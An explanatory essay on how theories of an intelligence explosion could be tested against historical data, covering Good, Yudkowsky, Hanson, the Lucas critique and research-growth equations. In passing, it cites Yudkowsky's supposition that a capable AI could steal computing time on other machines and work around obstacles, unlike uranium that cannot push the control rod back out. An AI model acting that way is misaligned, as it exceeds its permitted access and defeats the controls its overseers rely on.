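# How to test theories of an intelligence explosion against history

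## What intelligence-explosion theories claim and what testing them would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Theories of it are attempts to predict whether progress would speed up, hold a steady pace or stall once AI does the work of improving AI. AI systems already do part of that work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) lists as examples better algorithms for training neural networks, a faster way to multiply matrices, code for new AI systems and automated experiments.

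For decades, people argued about an intelligence explosion mostly in words, by comparing it to past changes such as the start of farming or the steady improvement of computer chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that each side instead write its theory as an explicit model and state which past observations would prove the model wrong.

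### Good's argument and its missing step

The British statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

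Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because even if each machine can design a better one, nothing follows about how much better it will be. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a simple counterexample, a system whose every gain is half the one before. If it starts at 100, it might go to 150, 175, then 187.5, and it keeps improving forever without passing 200. Good did make one guess that bears on the size of the gains. He thought that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one, but he offered no evidence for this.

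The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as premises: there will be human-level AI, then AI above the human level, then AI far above it. The last step requires his proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, increasing intelligence by a given amount yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. Critics have challenged this premise ever since. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations of systems do not imply sustained acceleration.

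### Growth shapes and elasticity

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount in each period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. One that grows exponentially gains the same percentage, as in 100, 110, 121, 133, so its doubling time stays constant. At 10% per period, it doubles in a little over seven periods.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord retells an example that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Speed is 2 times the original after two years, 4 times after three and 8 times after three and a half. If this continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four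 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The claim is only that the curve might fit well over a large range before something stops the growth.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself at equal intervals grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100,000,000, but it is always finite. The literature often conflates faster-than-exponential growth with growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

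Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others are held fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.5, and quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the discoveries. Elasticity quantifies the step missing from Good's argument. Under the proportionality thesis, the elasticity of the successor's intelligence with respect to the designer's is 1, so a 10% gain leads to another 10% gain, without end. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

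### Three positions on the returns

Yudkowsky calls the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, or a population of AIs, uses computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms to do cognitive work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds, and those minds do the next round of work. The returns are how much the minds improve for a given investment.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fission. A thousand neutrons lead to 900 and then 810 if k is 0.9, so the reaction dies out, but they lead to 1,100 and then 1,210 if k is 1.1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k may be about 2.3.

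How fast a chain reaction grows depends on both k and how quickly the neutrons arrive. About 0.6% of the neutrons from fission arrive late, from the breakdown of short-lived products, and without them the pile's k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer this as an argument by analogy, and he points out that a capable AI would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out.

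He attaches three positions to three ranges of k.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems are exponentially large, so exponentially more computing power gives only linear gains in performance. An AI that invests work w gets back something like log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. If w is one million and the logarithm is base ten, the first return is 6, and reinvesting it raises the return to only 6.0000026. In this future, engineers can build a machine with the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and hiring people costs less. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential hardware improvement gave linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, which fits the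 premise about computing power. But those results concern better hardware, and a self-improving AI could also work on its algorithms.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of clever agents that reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, replacing biological agents with AI makes no essential difference. Any single AI is small compared with an economy of billions of people, so AI raises the growth rate gradually, until the economy perhaps doubles every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

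Yudkowsky himself holds the third position, that prompt k is far above 1. He argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not grow exponentially harder to produce. He also argues that people could not use the gains from farming, science and computers to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other machines, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this third position, a narrower usage than the general sense of a rapid escalation by AI improving AI.

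### Why a trend cannot simply be extended

People who expect a fizzle favour the record of search algorithms, those who expect combustion favour the world economy, and those who expect an explosion favour human ancestry. Yudkowsky lists a dozen such records, and their trends differ in shape. If forecasters extrapolate from the record they think most resembles AI, the result mostly reflects the opinion that guided their choice. Extrapolation would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the record, because a trend depends on the conditions that produced it, and an intelligence explosion would change those conditions.

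Economists faced this problem in the 1970s. The Phillips curve describes a pattern in past data in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Large forecasting models included the pattern, and some economists took it to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas challenged this view in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*.

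In Lucas's model a firm sees the price of its own product at once but has to guess the general price level. When its price goes up, the firm cannot tell whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are rising, so it hedges and produces somewhat more. Summed over the economy,

$$y - y^{*} = c\,(p - p^{e})$$

where $y - y^{*}$ is output above its normal trend, $p$ is the price level, $p^{e}$ is the level people expected and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose people expect 2% inflation and get 4%. Output rises. A statistician who studies years in which average inflation held steady will find a dependable link between inflation and output. Now let the government hold inflation at 4% for good. People come to expect 4%, the bracket goes to zero, and the extra output disappears.

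More data from the old regime would not have exposed the mistake. Lucas praised the models for forecasting the next few quarters well, but he held that this success was no evidence about what a new policy would do. Economists responded to the Lucas critique by looking for microfoundations, which are explicit accounts of the underlying causes of an observed trend, meant to stay valid when the trend changes.

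Yudkowsky applies the lesson to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The first time he was in a room with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he asked about Kurzweil's graph of a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. He wanted to know why the trend would hold its old pace once minds with a billion times the computing power were working on chips. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going, and suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the designers' intelligence.

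Yudkowsky saw no reason for the doubling time of computing speed to be fixed in calendar time, since it ought to depend on the engineers who improve the chips. If engineers of fixed speed double computing speed in 18 months, then engineers who run on those computers should need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, and the whole series of doublings would be over in 36 months. He did not believe that figure, but he thought progress with faster researchers should beat the old trend, unless chips happened to become much harder to design just as AIs took up the work. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months for each new generation of chips.

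The direction is better supported than any number. Ord points out that Moore's Law has needed ever more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly a factory can produce a new kind of chip, however fast the chip's designers think. Yudkowsky treats Kurzweil's reply as off the cuff, which is fair. Ord notes that in print Kurzweil favoured an equation with faster-than-exponential growth and thought such growth was already visible in the long-run data.

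### Hanson's case for the outside view

Hanson distrusts this way of reasoning. He and Yudkowsky debated it on their blogs in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

He starts from a finding in psychology. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping answer too optimistically, and the date they finished last year is a better forecast. The more detail they imagine, the less accurate their predictions are. Project planners who know every detail of a job misjudge it more than experienced outsiders who know only how similar jobs went. Psychologists call the detailed estimate the inside view and the comparison with past cases the outside view. A story in which an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code, becoming smarter each time, is an inside view with many steps, and errors accumulate with each step.

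Transistors per chip are easy to count, but nobody has an instrument that measures "difficulty" or "optimization power". Hanson, as quoted by Yudkowsky, complains that new mechanisms and abstractions are far too easy to generate. Where data are plentiful, people soon discover which ones are bad, but nothing will correct a bad one about the far future. He therefore argues against trying out new concepts on the far future and says "we should insist they first show their value nearby".

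Hanson also had a historical case, Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had astonished the profession by demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a tight loop of self-improvement could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, this team seemed a likely candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to a weak loop, in which too little of the team's output made the inventors better at inventing.

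Some evidence from economics supports Hanson. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested the Lucas critique in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, using American data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes a marked change in monetary policy in 1979. They compared equations derived from the choices of forward-looking people and firms with plain equations fitted to past values. The plain equations fitted far better, and some of the forward-looking ones were less stable across changes of policy. A model that describes causes is therefore not necessarily reliable, because it may describe the wrong ones.

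Yudkowsky's main reply is that people who take the outside view of an intelligence explosion each pick a different class of past events and get a different answer. The outside view works for Christmas shopping because this Christmas closely resembles the last. For an intelligence explosion, Kurzweil picked Moore's Law, Hanson picked jumps in economic growth such as those that came with farming and industry, and an online commentator picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Each thinks their choice is obvious, and the method provides no way to settle the disagreement. People disagree about causal models too, but they can break a model into its supposed causes and check those one by one.

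This is a good answer to the claim that past cases alone can determine the forecast, but a much weaker one to Hanson's demand that new concepts first be shown to work on nearby cases. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own gave only vague, qualitative predictions. His 2013 proposal in effect accepts Hanson's demand, since a model of causes would have to account for chips, chess programs and human evolution before anyone trusted it about AI.

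### Refuting a theory of an event that has not happened

History can test a forecast of an intelligence explosion only indirectly, by contradicting the assumption behind it. A rule for how improvement responds to effort also implies what past efforts should have produced. Given the engineers and budgets of the past, the rule yields a history of chips that can be compared with the real one. Yudkowsky argues, for instance, that a smooth difficulty curve steep enough to stop AI chip designers would also have held human engineers to slower-than-exponential progress, which is not what happened. If he is right, and the measurements of chips and effort are sound, history rules out that curve, though an intelligence explosion could still fizzle for some other reason. The absence of an explosion so far is much weaker evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) counts sixty years without one against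 Good, and Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That date was wrong, but Good's main claim is about what follows once such a machine exists, so years without the machine cannot test it. Passing a historical test does not prove a theory either. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that a model that held steady through every past change of policy may still break under one that has not yet occurred.

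## The procedure: from a stated position to a testable model

Four years before Yudkowsky made his proposal, Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) reviewed the published mathematical models. "Singularity" is a loose term for technological change so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word, one of which was an intelligence explosion. He found many equations for the growth of populations, cities, economies and technical knowledge, but reported a "notable lack of models" for an intelligence explosion itself.

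Solomonoff's 1985 model comes closest. In its full form, the research community is a fixed number of people plus a growing stock of machines. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and faster as the community grows. If each year's spending initially adds as much research capacity as the whole community started with, the community's capacity becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21 years. But the equations only add up research capacity, with no term for a mind that is better designed than its designer.

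Sandberg thought the missing model might be the hardest problem in the field, since it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least some way to bound their abilities. He also doubted that data on the overall pace of change, such as world population, economic output or lists of historical turning points, could support or refute a model of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quotes the finding about missing models. He gets around the doubt about history by testing the components of a theory, such as how much more capable minds become as brains grow, instead of the overall pace of change.

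### Why write it down at all

Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit of a formal model to come from writing down reasoning that people otherwise keep in their heads, so that others can inspect it. He did not expect exact predictions. Macroeconomists have many formal models and still argue about whether a given prediction came true, because the link between model and data is loose.

Writing the "fizzle" position as a formula almost at once exposed two problems that were not visible when the claim was only that exponential effort produces linear gains. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *New report*, his announcement of the paper, a reader objected to the sum used to illustrate the position, log(w) + log(log(w)) + .... If w is one million and the logarithms are base ten, the first three terms are 6, 0.78 and −0.11, and the next is undefined. The September 2013 version has a different sequence,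 which does converge. The reader also asked what units cognitive work came in, and that objection still applies because the new sequence adds w to its own logarithm.

### What each position must supply

Anyone with a position has to begin with growth curves, functions that relate cumulative investment in cognition to the improvement obtained. They must be exact enough that the output follows from the investment by calculation, with no room for judgement. Take someone who thinks that larger brains bring steeply diminishing returns. A simple version, made up here for illustration, is that each tenfold increase in brain volume adds one step of intelligence:

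$$I = \log_{10} V$$

where $V$ is brain volume relative to some reference animal and $I$ is the number of steps above it. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so on this curve people are 0.6 of a step above chimpanzees.

Nobody can check the 0.6 until the defender explains how the curve relates to observations and puts both in the same units. Suppose the defender accepts a test that places humans two steps above chimpanzees. The curve would then wrongly predict that a human brain is a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's.

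The defender could reply that human brains are also better wired, so volume was not the only thing that changed. Yudkowsky thinks that better wiring is probably why larger brains became a net advantage. He therefore asks, finally, for a list of assumptions about how regular the curves are and how they constrain one another. The defender would have to state, for example, whether wiring has its own curve, whether that curve must be smooth, and whether the difficulty engineers face should have the same shape as the difficulty evolution faced. Without such limits, a defender can make any curve fit the data by adjusting it wherever the two disagree.

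Yudkowsky wants each position to start from a model space, which is all the curves and combinations of curves that it treats as possible. The modeller rules out those that conflict with history and forecasts from all the rest, so the forecast is wide if the remaining curves diverge. Fitting a single best curve would hide how uncertain we are about the past, since nobody knows exactly how hard it was for natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Where a record is very regular, as with Moore's Law, Yudkowsky would also give extra weight to the curves that predicted it within a narrow range. Such a record is also a test of the method, because a model that cannot reproduce even the past steadiness of Moore's Law has starting assumptions that are too loose.

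### The three steps

Step One is to do this for one speaker at a time, without settling who is right. The result is the speaker's model space, the curves the speaker thinks history has excluded, the constraints among the remaining curves, and the forecast that follows. Work on a position can end here if no set of curves makes sense of the argument, or if every set that does includes curves with suspicious kinks.

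Turning Hanson's position into a testable model would take a lot of work. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a post from February 2013, he says the world's overall growth rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Many dozens of other factors came and went without such a jump. He concludes that one more factor, the ability of AIs to redesign minds, is unlikely to cause one unless there is reason to think it unusually powerful. To formalise this, someone would have to count the factors. If there were 60, the base rate would be one jump per 20 factors, and with 300 it would be one per 100. There is no agreed rule for what counts as a factor, and Hanson calls the resulting prior "useful if weak".

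Step Two puts the separate positions into one format, using a shared set of curves that a reader can combine to reconstruct any of them. Its main product is a large table that lists which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical observations are hard to reconcile with each assumption. A reader could then see, for instance, that one position needs an unexplained bend at the human level and another does not. Yudkowsky wants whoever compiles the table to stop there, without ranking the positions or making a forecast.

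Step Three is to build one model that describes what a reasonable person should believe about the intelligence explosion. The model space has to be broad enough to contain something close to the truth. If real growth were hyperbolic and no combination of assumptions in the model could produce a hyperbola, the exercise would be wasted. The modeller starts by giving more weight to simpler and more regular curves, then updates the weights on history and samples from the result to answer questions. Finally, the modeller runs a sensitivity analysis, changing parts of the model slightly to see how much the answers change, and deleting parts to see whether the remaining parts can predict the deleted ones.

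Yudkowsky thought that everything up to Step Three would take a PhD thesis or a funded team, and that Step Three might fail because data are so scarce. With little data, the results depend heavily on the initial weights, and judging what counts as "simple" is partly a matter of taste. Sandberg had already warned that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. Yudkowsky wanted researchers without a strong bias in either direction or towards neutral or uncertain results. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, which is a good reason for someone else to run the test.

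### Which questions it could answer

Yudkowsky expected a finished model to give crude answers to a handful of questions. It might rule out some possibilities because they require growth curves that conflict with history or bend for no reason. He thought it would rule out the idea that AI will reach the human level and then stop. Other possibilities might hold in nearly every model that fits the past. For the rest, the model might show that nobody can know the answer, which would still be useful because people would then know to prepare for several outcomes.

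He most wanted answers that would change what people do. He asked how steep the curve of self-improvement is near the human level. The world may have time to react if an AI has used up the easy improvements by the time it reaches that level, but may not if its improvement is still speeding up. He also asked whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, since smooth growth would make a promising but slow system less worrying. Finally, he wanted to know whether an AI well below human ability could set off an intelligence explosion. He could not see how to find this out, but he saw no strong argument that it was unknowable.

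Yudkowsky thought the date could not be predicted. His example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 how much computing power would match a human brain. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that level in 2008, earlier than Moravec had predicted, without producing human-level AI. The date depends on the hardware trend and on how much hardware the unknown software will need, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about getting data on warning signs, and on whether smarter researchers would help an AI project more than a thousand times as much computing power would. He now looks too pessimistic on the last question, because researchers have begun to estimate how far computing power can replace research labour.

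### What happened to the proposal

Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the problem. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers and offered to consider funding good work. The main follow-up, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), came within months. Grace collected data on how much algorithms had improved in areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. MIRI wrote in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, that the work was meant to shed light on intelligence explosion microeconomics.

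These are the quantified observations that Yudkowsky's method needs, but they are not yet growth curves. For example, MIRI reports that the factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades in which computing power rose 10,000-fold, and that the share due to hardware is unclear. To get a curve, someone would also have to know how much research effort went in.

Most of the first reactions were about whether the work was worth doing. When the 2008 debate came out as an e-book that included Yudkowsky's report, an economist at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on gradual change but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, since "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". This is a fair complaint about stories of self-improving machines, but it has less force against a plan to compare growth curves with data. Hanson read a draft of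 Grace's findings on the mailing list, but he later told a reader of his blog that he had not seen Yudkowsky's report.

Hanson defended economists' models against the charge that they omit what matters. His 1998 growth model has machines that do human work and become steadily cheaper. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky objected that it contained no minds faster than human ones, and Hanson replied that a simple model has to leave things out. Economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that varied only speed would implicitly hold the others fixed. Yudkowsky answered with the old joke that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, meaning that a hundred times as many researchers are not as good as researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Hanson agreed that a model could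 reasonably treat speed separately in the research sector. By the end, their disagreement had nearly narrowed to one curve, the output of research as a function of thinking speed, which would make a good row in the table of Step Two.

Since then, many people have written equations, often without linking them to history. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has one in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the system's resistance to improvement. In one of his examples, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, points out that Bostrom meant his equations "for illustration only", so the past cannot refute them.

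Economists have mostly modelled economic growth, which Yudkowsky had set apart from an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, partly resembles Step Two. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed it, praised the balance in its treatment of rival readings of the historical record and in its range of growth models. In a more recent paper, Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that bottlenecks, which they call weak links, hold growth back. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He remarks that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, whose building blocks a growth economist would have recognised ten years earlier. Hanson, who distrusts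 untried concepts, would count that as a strength, but it is a weakness if smarter researchers would find ways around the bottlenecks.

Hanson has also named some evidence that would change his view. According to notes by the research group AI Impacts, it includes examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system, and important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He also asked for concrete outside-view models and complained that people worried about AI risk rarely engage with critics.

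Step One is therefore about half done. Newer models, such as the network model of Cunningham and others, supply explicit equations, but few people have written down which past observations would have ruled out their own position. Nobody has published the table that Step Two calls for or carried out Step Three. Forecasters sample thousands of parameter values within one growth equation, but the resulting spread of answers is valid only if the equation has the right shape, and Yudkowsky wanted to treat the shape as uncertain too.

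## Writing a position as a growth equation

Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves on a fixed stock of computers, start from an equation economists developed to describe how research produces new ideas. Older positions in the debate can also be written as equations, and they are simple enough to show the method. The modeller names the input and the output, writes a function linking them, and calculates what happens when the output becomes the new input.

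### The fizzle and the speed-up

The fizzle is already stated as a function, in which cognitive work w yields a return of log(w). With natural logarithms and w at 1,000, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the next return only to 6.915, and later rounds barely change it. Starting with a thousand times as much work only doubles the first return, to 13.8.

The levelling-off depends on how one reads "reinvested". Yudkowsky's sequence adds the return to w as a single lump. An AI that kept working would add to the total all the time, so the logarithm could equally well be its rate of work:

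$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \ln W$$

where $W$ is the total work so far. In this version $W$ grows from 1,000 to 2,000 in about 137 units of time and reaches 4,000 after another 250. The AI's ability, $\ln W$, goes from 6.9 to 7.6 to 8.3, and it keeps rising ever more slowly without a ceiling. Both versions have logarithmic returns, so anyone who expects a fizzle has to specify whether improvement stops or merely slows down.

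Yudkowsky's naive speed-up, in which engineers who run on their own chips finish the whole series of doublings in 36 months, can also become an equation. The input is the engineers' thinking time and the output is computing speed. Let $S$ be speed relative to the start, and let $g$ be the growth rate that gives an 18-month doubling, about 0.0385 a month. Human engineers produce $dS/dt = gS$. Engineers who think $S$ times as fast fit $S$ months of thought into each calendar month, so

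$$\frac{dS}{dt} = gS \times S = gS^2, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 - gt}$$

This hyperbola reaches infinity at $t = 1/g$, after about 26 months. The original series takes ten months longer because its engineers switch to faster chips only after each doubling, whereas in the equation they speed up continuously. Solomonoff's example has the same structure, with a first doubling of two years. Neither version has a term for chips becoming harder to improve.

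### The research equation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show what happens when improvements get harder to find. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Two AIs need 3 months for the 6 papers, and four AIs need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. The boundary between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because the doubled workforce then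 completes each one in the same time.

The general form has two inputs, research effort and the current state of the software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, and $R$ is research effort. Ord traces the equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Chad Jones, which explained why economies grew steadily while the number of researchers grew fast.

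The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research effort. A value below 1 means that people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's results. β (beta) describes how fast further progress gets harder. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

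If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of computers. When $A$ doubles, each AI researcher needs half the computing power, so the same computers run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, $R = kA$ for some constant $k$, and substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad g_A = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

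The growth rate rises with $A$ if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this with the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$. When research is fully automated, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential. In the toy model λ is 1, so r is 0.63 if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.71 if it takes one and a half times as many.

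The substitution assumes that research needs only AI labour, but it also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour can replace computing power and got different answers from two models.

One more derivation connects the equation to history. Suppose that, while humans do the research, $A$ grows at a constant percentage rate. Then $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$ has to stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of $R$, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of $A$. Setting them equal gives

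$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 9, for example, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. So r can be estimated from a period when humans did the research, before AI could automate it. But the relation holds only if growth was steady. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the evidence for a constant rate of software progress quite weak, and they suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. Even a steady record determines only the ratio of λ to β, because any pair with the same ratio fits equally well.

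### A worked example

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into the equation. They average central estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after

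$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.39} \approx 8.5$$

doublings, which raise $A$ about 370-fold. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. They round up to nine doublings and find that these take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 4.5-month first doubling reflects today's pace, so the example leaves out any jump in research effort at the moment of full automation. Eth and Davidson guess that such a jump might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Every duration in the example scales with the first one, so if the first doubling took one month, the 17 months would shrink to less than four. The equation also stops being believable at some point, because after the first nine doublings, which take 17 months, it fits in infinitely many more before the end of month 19.

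A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ, since the parameter describes duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged, themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate the individual exponents well, and they hope the ratio is more reliable.

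That would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. In the table, r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, while λ varies.

| λ | β | Doublings of A until progress is ten times as fast | Total rise in A | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
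| 0.50 | 0.36 | 24 | 15-million-fold | 44 months |

If λ is 0.5, software would have to become 15 million times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach its limits long before that. An r of 1.39 is therefore compatible with both a sharp acceleration and one that barely begins.

It is easy to misread r when comparing papers, because Ord uses it for the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$ instead of the ratio. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, and with Chan and colleagues' values both are 1.39 because β is so close to 1. In the last row of the table, the ratio is still 1.39 but the exponent is only 1.14.

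### What comes from the choice of equation

The feedback itself is a claim about the world. More efficient AI means more AI researchers, who find improvements faster, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. It does not follow that the rate of progress is $A$ raised to a fixed power. Economists use powers because they are convenient and cover both slow and fast growth. Ord checked which results survive when the rate of progress can be any function of $A$:

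$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Climbing a small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. Adding up the steps from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity gives

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. With $f(A) = A^2$ and a start at 1, the total is 1. With $f(A) = A$, which is exponential growth, the total is infinite, so $A$ stays finite at every date. When $f(A)$ is a power of $A$, any exponent above 1 gives a finite total. That is why papers that use the research equation treat faster-than-exponential growth and growth to infinity as the same thing.

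When $f(A) = A \log A$, the percentage growth rate is $\log A$, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. But $A$ is still finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a given level increases as $\log(\log A)$, which also has no limit, though it rises extremely slowly. A quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three.

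This function could arise if each AI researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, $A$, because they learn a little from one another. Their total output is then $A \log A$. Kurzweil favoured this equation in print on the same grounds, and he liked that it avoided infinity, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. Ord considers the function plausible but admits that only a narrow range of assumptions produces it. Duplicated work or growing difficulty would easily push growth below $A \log A$, while squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth reach infinity in finite time.

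If $f$ is a power of $A$, its elasticity is the same at every level of $A$, so a good estimate made today would show whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that without this assumption, no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out such growth, because the behavior of $f$ at higher levels of $A$ can offset anything measured at lower ones. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. In his example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who knew only the power form would conclude that the measure was on a hyperbola, but if the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and never reach infinity.

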